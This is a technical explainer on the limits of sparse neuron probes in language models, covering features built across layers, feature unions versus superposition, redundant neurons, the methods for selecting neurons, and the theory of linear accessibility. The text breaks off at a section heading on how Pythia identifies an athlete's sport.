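# The limits of sparse probes: features built across layers, feature unions mistaken for superposition, and redundant neurons

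## Sparse probes and three things they can miss

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that uses a handful of neurons in a neural network to predict whether the input has some property, for example whether a text is in French or a name belongs to a politician. Researchers use it to find out which neurons carry information about that property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to large language models and describes three of its limits. A sparse probe can't detect a feature that the model builds up over several layers. It has trouble distinguishing neurons that each serve many unrelated features from neurons that each cover one part of a broad feature. It may also miss neurons that matter because other neurons already supply the same information.

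### Neurons and the residual stream

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long list of numbers for each token. That list is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and the layers change it in one way only, by adding to it. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both take the stream as input and add their output back on:

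stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Whatever one layer passes on to a later one goes through this sum.

Inside the MLP sits another list of numbers, and these are the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the (normalised) stream x, adds a constant b, and puts the result through a nonlinear function σ, which turns most negative values into something close to zero:

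activation = σ(w · x + b)

A second set of weights then turns all the activations into the MLP's output. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for one of these activations, taken just after σ, and not for a coordinate of the residual stream or of the MLP's output. Llama models multiply each activation by a second weighted sum before applying the output weights, so there the neuron is the product. The smallest model in the study has 12,288 neurons over 6 layers. The largest has 524,288 over 32 layers, or 16,384 per layer.

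*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings to show why there is little reason to expect a given coordinate to stand for anything in particular. If we multiply the embeddings by an invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the next weights, the model computes exactly what it did before, but coordinate 17 now stands for something else. The same argument applies to the residual stream.

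Neurons can't be rotated this way without changing the result. Suppose two neurons are about to take the values 3 and −3, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The result is (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about (4.2, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3). The results differ because σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

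Some evidence suggests that features often align with single neurons, at least partly. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the early layers of one model, the best single neurons predicted two-word phrases better than the best random mixtures of neurons did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of components that account for subject–verb agreement. The sets they found were about 100 times smaller among neuron activations than among coordinates of the MLP's output. Someone who records the MLP's output instead of the neuron activations, one matrix multiplication earlier, may therefore conclude that nothing in the layer is sparse.

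### What a probe does, and what sparsity adds

To build a probe, a researcher collects examples labeled, say, French or not French, runs them through the model and records the activations. She then fits a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on held-out examples. Gurnee and colleagues do this separately for each layer.

An ordinary probe on their largest model may put weight on all 16,384 neurons of a layer. A k-sparse probe may put weight on at most k of them, and with k = 1 it amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. (Choosing the k neurons is a problem in its own right, since nobody can try every subset.)

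Sparse probes localise information better than dense ones. A dense probe shows that the information is somewhere in the layer, while a sparse probe identifies particular neurons that a researcher can inspect.

The other advantage of sparsity is that it limits what the probe can compute by itself. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of using GPT-3 as the "probe" and letting it read only the model's token embeddings. It would find almost any feature, but the result would be about GPT-3 rather than the model being studied. Even a linear probe can do some computation of its own. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, a probe that adds the two will seem to have discovered a "red triangle" feature. A probe with three weights has far less room than one with thousands to combine features like this or to memorise accidents of the dataset, but it could still produce the "red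 triangle" feature, which needs only two weights.

For scoring, plain accuracy is a poor guide when the feature is rare. Count the true positives (TP: French passages that the probe flags), the false positives (FP: other passages that it flags) and the false negatives (FN: French passages that it lets through). Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

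Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are French, and the probe flags 120 passages, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and F1 is about 0.82. A probe that never flags anything would be right on 90% of these passages but have an F1 of zero, which is why Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main measure.

### Features, and the ways neurons can carry them

In this literature, a feature is roughly a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French". The field hasn't settled on a more exact definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and don't firmly commit to any.

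A monosemantic neuron fires for one feature. In Pythia 1B, for instance, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for the programming language Go, which fires on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other languages. A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated features, like the neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. A few examples are enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic, but it's close to impossible to show that one is monosemantic, because some rare feature that also activates it may never appear in the sample. Even the same team's French neuron, which seems about as close to monosemantic as neurons get, fires on French names in text that isn't French.

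Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. It represented more than two when each feature was rarely active, using directions that were not all perpendicular. This causes interference, because each feature looks a little like its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm.

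Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features, so superposition of this kind implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network 10,000 neurons wide that represents only ten features. If those features don't align with individual neurons, the neurons will look polysemantic even though there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Superposition is a claim about the whole layer, and it is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity a researcher observes in a single neuron.

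A feature may also need several neurons even when none of them is polysemantic. A feature union is a broad feature whose narrower kinds are each represented by a separate neuron. For example, a model can represent "athlete" with one neuron for footballers, one for baseball players and one for basketball players. A feature intersection is a narrow feature whose conditions are each represented by a separate neuron, as when a model represents "living female footballer" with one neuron for living, one for female and one for footballer. Gurnee and colleagues call both cases "composition".

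A neuron is redundant on a given dataset when other neurons already supply what it could contribute about the label. For example, suppose one neuron fires on French and another fires on the letter é. In a dataset of French and English passages, they carry nearly the same information, so a probe that uses one gains little from adding the other. They would differ more if the dataset included Portuguese, which also contains é, so redundancy depends on the dataset as well as the neurons.

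A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit, called a latent, is a candidate feature that nobody had to label in advance.

SAEs became popular because of polysemantic neurons, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe as a roadblock to understanding what networks do internally. But results from Arora and colleagues suggest that SAEs have not made work on neurons obsolete. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, they could explain nearly all of a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement using about 200 neurons, an account as compact as the one from SAE latents.

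### The three limits, and what rests on them

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features fall into ten collections, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, LaTeX markup and facts about people such as occupation. Each feature is either a yes-or-no property or a category converted into a set of yes-or-no properties. This is broad coverage for a neuron study, but all seven models come from one family and were trained on the same data, and the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models in 2023.

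They write that sparse probes "cannot detect features built up over multiple layers" and cannot "easily distinguish" superposition from a union of independent, finer features. Because the method selects for the sparsest classifier, it may also leave out important neurons that are "redundant within the probing dataset".

For redundant neurons, the paper suggests iterative pruning, which means fitting a probe, removing the neurons it chose, and repeating this on the remaining neurons until nothing predictive is left. The paper mentions this method in only part of one sentence and reports no experiment with it. It does use adaptive thresholding, which also repeats a fit many times, but that procedure shrinks a single probe and doesn't look for the neurons that the probe left out. The paper also says that models almost certainly spread superposition and composition over several layers, a subtlety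 that the authors "blissfully ignore" and leave to future work.

These limits matter because claims to have found "the neurons for" something have multiplied, and people want to use them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) list claims about skill, knowledge, safety and hallucination neurons, and mention auditing and steering models as uses that such claims would support. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) proposes steering models through a sparse set of neurons across several layers.

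In *H-Neurons*, for example, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a sparse probe to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, which are plausible but false. The probe selected less than 0.1% of each model's neurons. In Mistral-7B, it classified 78.4% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The researchers then scaled the selected neurons' activations up and down. Amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's doubts and follow harmful instructions. The researchers propose using the neurons both to predict hallucination and as targets for intervention.

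Each limit would undermine a claim like this differently. When a model builds a feature across several layers, a probe on one layer may score badly, leading the researcher to wrongly report that the model has no neurons for the feature. Or the probe may score well on neurons that only respond to a result from earlier layers, so editing them comes too late to have much effect. Gurnee and colleagues may have run into this problem when they deleted single neurons that predicted people's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive, and the model's answers hardly got worse. They suggest that earlier layers may have already computed the fact, or that other neurons could make up for the missing one.

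Confusing a union with superposition means misjudging what each neuron represents. If "athlete" is a union of neurons for separate sports, someone could in principle adjust the baseball neuron without affecting the other sports. In superposition, each of these neurons also serves features unrelated to sport, and adjusting it disturbs them all. If "athlete" is a union, a monitor will also miss any kind of athlete that the dataset left out.

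When neurons are redundant, the set a sparse probe selects is one of several that would have worked as well. Cavus and colleagues repeated the hallucination work on Gemma 3 4B, with stricter labels and a probe that could choose from all 348,160 neurons in all layers at once. The probe detected hallucinations again, but 19 of the 22 neurons it selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons outside the selection. The results therefore supported the claim that the probe can detect hallucinations, but not the claim that the behaviour is located in these particular neurons. The selected neurons can still be used for monitoring, as long as the correlations hold on new data. Editing them is less reliable, because the neurons the probe didn't select may still produce the behaviour.

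These limits can also occur together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Each is in a different layer, so no probe on a single layer could identify them all. The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then removed the six in every combination and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from normal (by KL divergence, where zero means no change). The divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any single one never raised it above 0.07, even when that one was the layer-14 neuron, which produces most of the effect when the other five are removed.

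## Fitting a sparse probe and reading its accuracy curve

Fitting a sparse probe adds two steps to ordinary probing. The researcher narrows the layer down to some candidate neurons, then selects k of them before fitting the final classifier and scoring it. Repeating this for several values of k gives the accuracy curve. The researcher's choices, starting with the examples, affect which neurons are selected.

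### Building the dataset

Gurnee and colleagues use the feature "this is a politician" to show how much a probe's results depend on the negative examples. If every example is a name, of a politician or of someone else, a neuron that fires on anything political will separate the two groups, even though it also fires on "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens instead, few of them concern people, so a neuron that fires on any person will mostly separate the groups. A researcher looking for politician neurons therefore needs both other people and political text that names nobody among the negatives. In general, researchers can use a probe to rule out only the correlates they thought to include in the negatives.

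For compound words such as "social security", the team used 2,000 passages that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that end in its second word after a different first word, so neither word alone is enough to identify the phrase. For verb tense, the negative examples were other verbs. For facts about people, the probe used only the surname, because first names correlate with gender, and the team included each name at most three times. All the language data came from parliamentary proceedings, a weakness the team couldn't fix, so a probe for French might be responding to a style or topic.

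Rare negatives can inflate a probe's score even in a large dataset. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, measured against random tokens from the same papers. But less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

Neurons fire on individual tokens, while "French" is a property of a whole passage. Researchers therefore usually summarise each neuron's activations over a passage as a single number, either the mean or the maximum. The two can favour different neurons. A neuron that fires strongly on a single token in 500 almost disappears in the mean but stands out in the maximum. Gurnee and colleagues used the mean for languages and for code, where they skipped the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licences and other boilerplate. A neuron that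 fires only on French nouns also has a high mean in French passages, so researchers have to check activations on individual tokens to distinguish it from one that fires on French text generally.

### Choosing the neurons

A layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 730 billion sets of three. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it quickly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first narrowed the layer to the 1,024 neurons whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples, or to only 50 for their slowest method.

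The simplest selection methods score each neuron on its own and take the k best. The mean-difference score of neuron j is

s_j = | mean activation on positives − mean activation on negatives |

The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation inside them, so a neuron that fluctuates a lot needs a bigger difference to rank highly. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

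I(a_j; y) = H(y) − H(y | a_j)

Here H(y) is the entropy of the label y, a measure of uncertainty, and H(y | a_j) is the entropy that remains once the activation a_j is known. This score can detect a neuron that takes middle values on positive examples and very high or very low values on negative ones, although a linear probe can make little use of such a neuron.

None of these scores accounts for how neurons combine. Suppose neuron A fires on French and also on legal text, and neuron B fires only on legal text. If legal text is equally common in French and in other languages, B's activation carries no information about the label, so B scores zero. But subtracting B from A removes the legal part and leaves a clean signal for French. The mean-difference filter would discard B before any more sophisticated method could be applied to it.

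Other methods fit several neurons together, so that each neuron's weight depends on which others are available. (One consequence is that a near-duplicate of a chosen neuron adds little and tends to drop out.) L1 regularisation, also known as the lasso, fits a classifier to all the candidates while penalising the total size of the weights:

minimise Σ_i loss(y_i, w · x_i + b) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The sums run over the examples i and the neurons j. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the k largest. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) found on synthetic data that the lasso detected all the relevant variables but also kept returning irrelevant ones, however many examples it had. The lasso is therefore better for narrowing the set of candidate neurons than for making the final selection.

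Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to a large set of neurons, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits the probe on those, and repeats. Each refit adjusts the remaining weights to account for the neurons removed, and one run produces a probe at each k it steps through. A neuron dropped early can't return, even if it would have been useful in a smaller set.

Optimal sparse probing tackles the original problem directly:

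minimise Σ_i loss(y_i, w · x_i + b) + (1/2γ) Σ_j w_j², with at most k of the w_j non-zero

The constant γ sets how strongly the second term keeps the weights small. The method uses an algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues that can prove a set is the best without trying all the others. Let c(S) be the lowest value that a probe on the set S can reach. Bertsimas and colleagues show that c extends to a convex function, so a plane tangent to it at one point lies on or below it everywhere. The algorithm evaluates one set, adds the tangent plane there, and uses all the planes so far to choose the most promising set to try next. The planes also give a lower bound on c for every set, even untried ones. Once the best value found equals the smallest of these bounds, no other set can beat it. This is called a cutting-plane method because each plane cuts off sets that can't be optimal.

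The guarantee of optimality covers only the loss on the training data, with a particular penalty on the weights, among the 50 neurons that survived the filter. Gurnee and colleagues also stopped each run after 60 seconds, and runs often reached that limit, especially at larger k. Even with 50 candidates, there are 537 million sets of eight.

Whichever method they used to select the neurons, they then fitted an ordinary logistic regression to them, with extra weight on the rarer class, and scored it on held-out data.

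### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared five selection methods with a random choice of neurons. The F1 scores below are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| Method | How it selects | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | No selection | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | One at a time | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
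| F-statistic | One at a time | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | One at a time | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | Jointly | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | Jointly | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Adaptive thresholding is missing from the comparison, although the team relied on it for their results on model size.

The random row is a useful baseline for judging other probes. Eight randomly chosen neurons reach an F1 of 0.755, so an F1 of 0.75 at k = 8 is no evidence that a probe has found the neurons for a feature. This baseline may be somewhat higher than truly random selection would give, since the team describes the 1,024-neuron filter as part of every experiment. If the filter was applied here too, the "random" neurons came from a pool that already differed between the classes.

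At k = 1, L1 does worst, presumably because the largest weight in a classifier that uses many neurons may not belong to the best single neuron. By k = 8, the two joint methods lead by one to two points. That gain is small given how much longer they take to run, and the team suggests using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal method to improve and check the choice. They recommend adaptive thresholding for sweeps over many values of k.

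Methods with scores this close may have chosen different neurons. Bertsimas and colleagues classified lung cancers from the activity of 14,858 genes in 1,145 patients. The lasso selected 171 genes, their exact logistic regression 50 and their exact support vector machine (another linear classifier) 30, with similar accuracy. You couldn't tell from the accuracy alone which genes mattered, or even roughly how many, and the same is true of neurons.

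A probe's accuracy can also mislead about which ranking of neurons is better. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that accuracy depends both on the neurons a probe reads and on how well its classifier uses them. They ranked the 768 coordinates of word representations in the multilingual model M-BERT, which they call neurons, though these aren't MLP neurons in the sense used here. One ranking came from the weights of a linear classifier, another from a greedy search with a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations, and a third from mean differences. They tested both classifiers on every ranking, along with reversed and random versions.

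They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half, the top-ranked neurons beat random ones, which beat the bottom-ranked ones, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other classifier did with the ranking that should have suited it best. The bell-curve classifier also did relatively well at learning labels that the researchers had randomly assigned to words, which suggests it was partly memorising words.

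The remedy is to use the same classifier for every ranking. Gurnee and colleagues refit a logistic regression for each ranking, so the differences in their table reflect the neurons. They also present provable optimality as an answer, which is fair for the runs that finished and the neurons that passed the filter.

Even a fair comparison of rankings only measures the information in the neurons, which the model may not use. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether it does by shifting the top-ranked neurons towards their average for another value of the attribute and checking whether the output changed, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two in probing, but in M-BERT it was mostly the best at changing the attribute, and it needed fewer neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting its top 50 neurons changed the gender while keeping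 the right word in 37% of cases, whereas setting them to zero never did.

### Four shapes of curve

If accuracy is high at k = 1, one neuron separates the examples almost perfectly, but it isn't necessarily monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that detected a compound word almost without error but fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases on a wider range of text.

Precision and recall give a first hint about what the neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that it is polysemantic or represents something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, a neuron with high precision and low recall for verbs fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Precision only counts false positives in the dataset, so the neuron still needs checking on a broad sample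 of ordinary text.

If the curve rises with k, each added neuron contributes something. Superposition, a feature union or a feature intersection would produce this rise, but so would random neurons, whose average F1 rises by 0.18 between k = 1 and k = 8. The rise is informative only when compared with that baseline.

A model may use more neurons for a feature than the number at which the probe's F1 levels off. F1 counts only right and wrong answers, but later layers may need a wide gap between positives and negatives to use the feature without much noise, and adding neurons can widen that gap even after the probe classifies every example correctly. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the logistic loss, which keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. It fell steadily with k, roughly as a power law, and then stopped at a visible kink. They suggest, as a plausible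 reading, that the kink may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

**Low at small k, high for a dense probe.** The team's probe for falsehood had this shape. They used CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements, and had guessed that there might be a dedicated falsehood neuron. Sparse probes did poorly. Performance kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. (That is also the number of neurons the filter kept, so the gains may have stopped there because there were no candidates left.)

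A model that represents falsehood along a direction involving hundreds of neurons could produce such a curve. Gurnee and colleagues favour a more modest explanation, that the probe picked up a pattern of confusion associated with unexpected completions. A probe with a thousand weights can add up many weak cues like this and score well even if the model doesn't represent falsehood. Training the same probe on random labels, as Antverg and Belinkov did, would show how much it can memorise, but not whether it relies on a real correlate of falsehood such as surprise. Testing for that would require a dataset that includes surprising true statements and unsurprising false ones.

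The team got a similar result for prefixes and suffixes, perhaps for a more mundane reason. These are properties of a single token and are already present in its embedding, so the model has little need for dedicated neurons.

If accuracy stays low however many neurons the probe uses, the model may not represent the feature, or not in this layer. It may also represent a similar feature that the labels don't match. Gurnee and colleagues cite a model that other researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When squares were labeled "black" or "white", linear probes couldn't read the board, but non-linear probes could. Later work found that the model represented each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and linear probes worked with those labels.

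There is a further possibility, which is that the feature is present but no linear probe can read it.

### Present but not linearly readable

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that people often run together. Linear representation means that a layer's activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

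x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m

Here a_i is the direction for feature i, z_i is its strength on this input, and m is the number of features. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose product with x comes close to z_i. The representation can be linear without the features being accessible in this way, because the product contains more than the wanted feature:

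b_i · x = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i · a_j)

The sum on the right is interference from the other active features. If s features are active at once, their contributions could all have the same sign in the worst case, so each overlap b_i · a_j has to stay below about ε/s to keep the total error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so the layer needs a number of dimensions that grows with s², times a factor of log m to cover all m features.

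Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions does much better, because a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (s²/log s) · log(m/s) dimensions. A non-linear decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features able to produce x needs only about s · log(m/s). The lower bound for linear decoders also holds when the features are binary and the decoder is a linear classifier, as with a probe.

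*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with a million features, 100 of them active at once, a non-linear decoder would need about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two, so a model could store features that linear probes can't recover. These estimates set the formulas' unknown constants to one, so they illustrate the gap rather than measure it.

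The quadratic cost also comes from asking for a lot, namely that the probes work for every possible combination of active features. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a preprint from September, Vompa (2026) considers one fixed combination with randomly chosen feature directions, and finds that about s · log m dimensions are enough with high probability. Leaving noise aside, the bound on the chance that the reading for any one feature is off by ε or more is

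2 · exp(−dε² / 2s)

With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 1.2%. That rate could be acceptable for a single-feature probe, unless the feature is so rare that false alarms would far outnumber true positives. But real feature directions aren't random, and related features may interfere much more.

Experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that a linear probe's failures would show up on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. In one synthetic set-up, they trained a linear probe on examples where features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 appeared together, then tested it on examples where features 1 and 3 appeared together. The probe could fit the training combinations well and still fail on the new one. In larger versions with up to 500 features, linear probes reached about 83% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 92%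 for a non-linear decoder that had to learn the feature directions from data and about 97% for a decoder that was given the true directions.

The gap almost vanished on real activations. Dense linear probes averaged 95.6% on eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B and 92.2% in the much smaller Pythia-70M, and the non-linear decoder scored only about 0.2 points higher. These tests didn't involve new combinations of features, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does, so the failure seen in synthetic data could still occur in language models. The theory also fits the residual stream, where these activations came from, better than it fits MLP neurons. Neurons compute features as well as store them, and Gurnee and colleagues say this kind of superposition is less well understood.

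Linear inaccessibility could explain a low accuracy curve for a familiar label such as a topic or an occupation, but better labels and other layers are worth trying first because they are easier to check.

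## Why a probe on one layer misses a feature built over several

A sparse probe on one layer works when a small set of neurons in that layer represents the feature. If the model builds the feature over several layers, even the best single layer may contain only part of the information needed to detect it.

### Where the assumption enters

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their probes layer by layer and reported the highest held-out F1 that any layer reached. If a_ℓ stands for all the neuron activations in layer ℓ and g_ℓ for the probe on that layer, the score for one feature is

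score = max over ℓ of F1(g_ℓ(a_ℓ))

A probe g that could choose its k neurons anywhere in a model with L layers would have the score

score = F1(g(a_1, a_2, …, a_L))

A probe that can use neurons from several layers can also choose them all from any one of those layers, so apart from overfitting it should do at least as well as a one-layer probe. It has the advantage when useful neurons are in different layers.

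The same assumption affects probes for feature intersections such as "living female footballer". Gurnee and colleagues point out that a 3-sparse probe could identify living female footballers from neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer" only if all three neurons are in the same layer. If the footballer neuron is in layer 17 and the other two are in earlier layers, a probe on layer 17 will also flag footballers who are male or dead.

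Reporting only the best layer also hides how the score changes from layer to layer, which is often the first sign that the model builds the feature over several layers. It slightly inflates the reported score as well, because picking the best of 32 layers by held-out score favours layers that did well on the test examples partly by chance.

A probe on one layer can miss a feature built over several layers for three reasons. Each layer may add weak evidence that becomes strong only when combined with evidence from the others. Early layers may compute intermediate features that look nothing like the final one. Or the neurons for a single computation may be spread across several layers.

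### Weak evidence that adds up

Suppose five layers each contain one neuron that fires slightly more on positive examples than on negative ones. On negatives its activation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and on positives it varies around δ with the same standard deviation. This δ is the neuron's separation, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If the variation follows a normal curve and half the examples are positive, the best threshold lies halfway between the means, and

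accuracy = Φ(δ/2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. With δ = 1, the accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

The sum of the five activations has class means 5 apart. If the noise is independent across neurons, it partly cancels, so the standard deviation grows only to √5. The means are then 5/√5 = √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is Φ(1.12), or 87%.

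If the five neurons write along the same direction, their outputs add up in the residual stream, and later layers can use the sum. The table shows what a researcher would measure after each layer.

| Layer | Probe on that layer's neurons | Probe on the residual stream after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 69% | 81% |
| 4 | 69% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 87% |

Raising k doesn't help the probe on neurons, since no layer has a second informative neuron. The accuracy curve stays low and flat, as it would if the model didn't represent the feature at all. The contrast between the two columns shows that the model does represent it.

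With ten such layers the sum would reach 94%, and 99% would take 22. These figures depend heavily on the independence of the noise, which is doubtful in a real model. Neurons in neighbouring layers read nearly the same stream, so a misleading surname, say, may well fool all of them. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of ρ, the separation for n layers becomes

δ × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

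With ρ = 0.3, five layers reach only 77%, and adding more layers could not raise this above 82%. Pooling therefore helps most when the layers' errors differ.

### Intermediate features

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, use athletes' names to explain why a model might need intermediate steps. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball. Imagine a neuron that adds one number for the first name and one for the surname, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The totals obey

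(Michael + Jordan) + (Tim + Duncan) = (Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan)

If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both pass the threshold, at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan must pass it too, even if neither is a basketball player.

A network can recognize the names of basketball players in two steps. An early layer can have one neuron that fires only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and another that does the same for "Tim" and "Duncan". A neuron in a later layer can then add up the outputs for all the players.

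If a researcher probed the early layer for "basketball player" on a dataset with 500 basketball players, the Michael Jordan neuron would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/500, giving an F1 of about 0.004. The researcher would conclude that the layer contains nothing about basketball, although the later neuron depends on the neurons in that layer. A real model is unlikely to have a separate neuron for every person, so each of its intermediate neurons would probably fire for many unrelated names and have poor precision as well.

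Letting the probe read several layers may not solve this. A neuron that carries little information about the label adds little to a probe for that label, whichever layer it is in. A researcher would need labels for the intermediate features to find such neurons with a probe, and usually nobody knows what those features are.

### One computation scattered over layers

In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that jointly represent a feature are in different layers. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) presents this as a natural next step for a field that looked for features first in single neurons and then in groups of neurons within a layer. It discusses cross-layer superposition as one way a model with half as many neurons as another might match its capacity. This would require the number of features stored across layers to grow faster than the number of neurons.

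A toy network shows how the scattering could work. It takes d yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are on at any time, and computes the AND of every pair. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 inputs, but the network uses only d neurons.

In one version of the idea, each neuron adds up a random selection of the inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of two particular inputs, we average all the neurons that include both. If both inputs are on, each of these neurons is at least 1. If not, most are at zero, because so few inputs are on at once. Each neuron is used to read many ANDs, so some will fire because of other inputs, but averaging reduces their effect.

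The neurons can also be assigned to layers at random. Every layer reads the inputs from one part of the residual stream and writes its results to a separate part, so no layer changes another's inputs. The network still computes exactly what it did before, but each AND gate is now spread across layers. With ten layers, a probe on one of them can use only about a tenth of the neurons for a given pair, which is too few to average out the false alarms. A probe on the residual stream halfway up would find averages that include only about half of those neurons.

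Each neuron here is involved in many features, whereas each of the five neurons in the five-layer example was a poor detector of one feature. The two cases still look much alike in probe results, because a one-layer probe scores poorly in both and pooling the layers would help in both.

Whether trained models build features across layers on a large scale is an open question, but theory offers a possible reason for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, where a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them. If neurons for computing are scarce, using neurons from several layers would make sense, though this is an inference from the theory and not an observation. Shilov and colleagues found six vowel neurons in Llama, each in a different layer, which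 shows that neurons for one job can be spread across layers in a real model but doesn't establish superposition.

### What a one-layer probe can still find

The claim that sparse probes cannot detect features built up over multiple layers is slightly too strong. After the last of these layers, the completed feature is in the residual stream, where a linear probe may read it easily. A neuron in a later layer may also respond to it. In the five-layer example, a neuron in layer 6 that reads the accumulated sum could separate the classes with 87% accuracy, and a 1-sparse probe would find that neuron.

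The probe detects the feature but doesn't identify the neurons in layers 1 to 5 that built it. Good scores in several consecutive layers also don't show that all of those layers help build the feature, because the residual stream carries a finished feature forward until something overwrites it.

A probe on the residual stream can give some help in tracing a feature back to neurons. The stream x is a sum, so the probe's score w · x splits exactly into contributions (leaving out constants):

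w · x = w · embedding + Σ_ℓ w · attention output_ℓ + Σ_j a_j (w · o_j)

The last sum runs over every neuron j in the layers so far, where a_j is the neuron's activation and o_j is its output weights. A researcher can rank neurons from all these layers by how much each raises or lowers the score. In the five-layer example, this would recover all five neurons, but it would miss intermediate neurons, whose output reaches the probe only through other neurons. For such a neuron, w · o_j may be zero even if the whole computation depends on it.

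How much this matters depends on what a researcher claims. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features from saying that a feature is present to explaining the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the lower end. A researcher who wants to say where the model computes a feature also needs to identify the earlier neurons.

### How Pythia finds an athlete's sport

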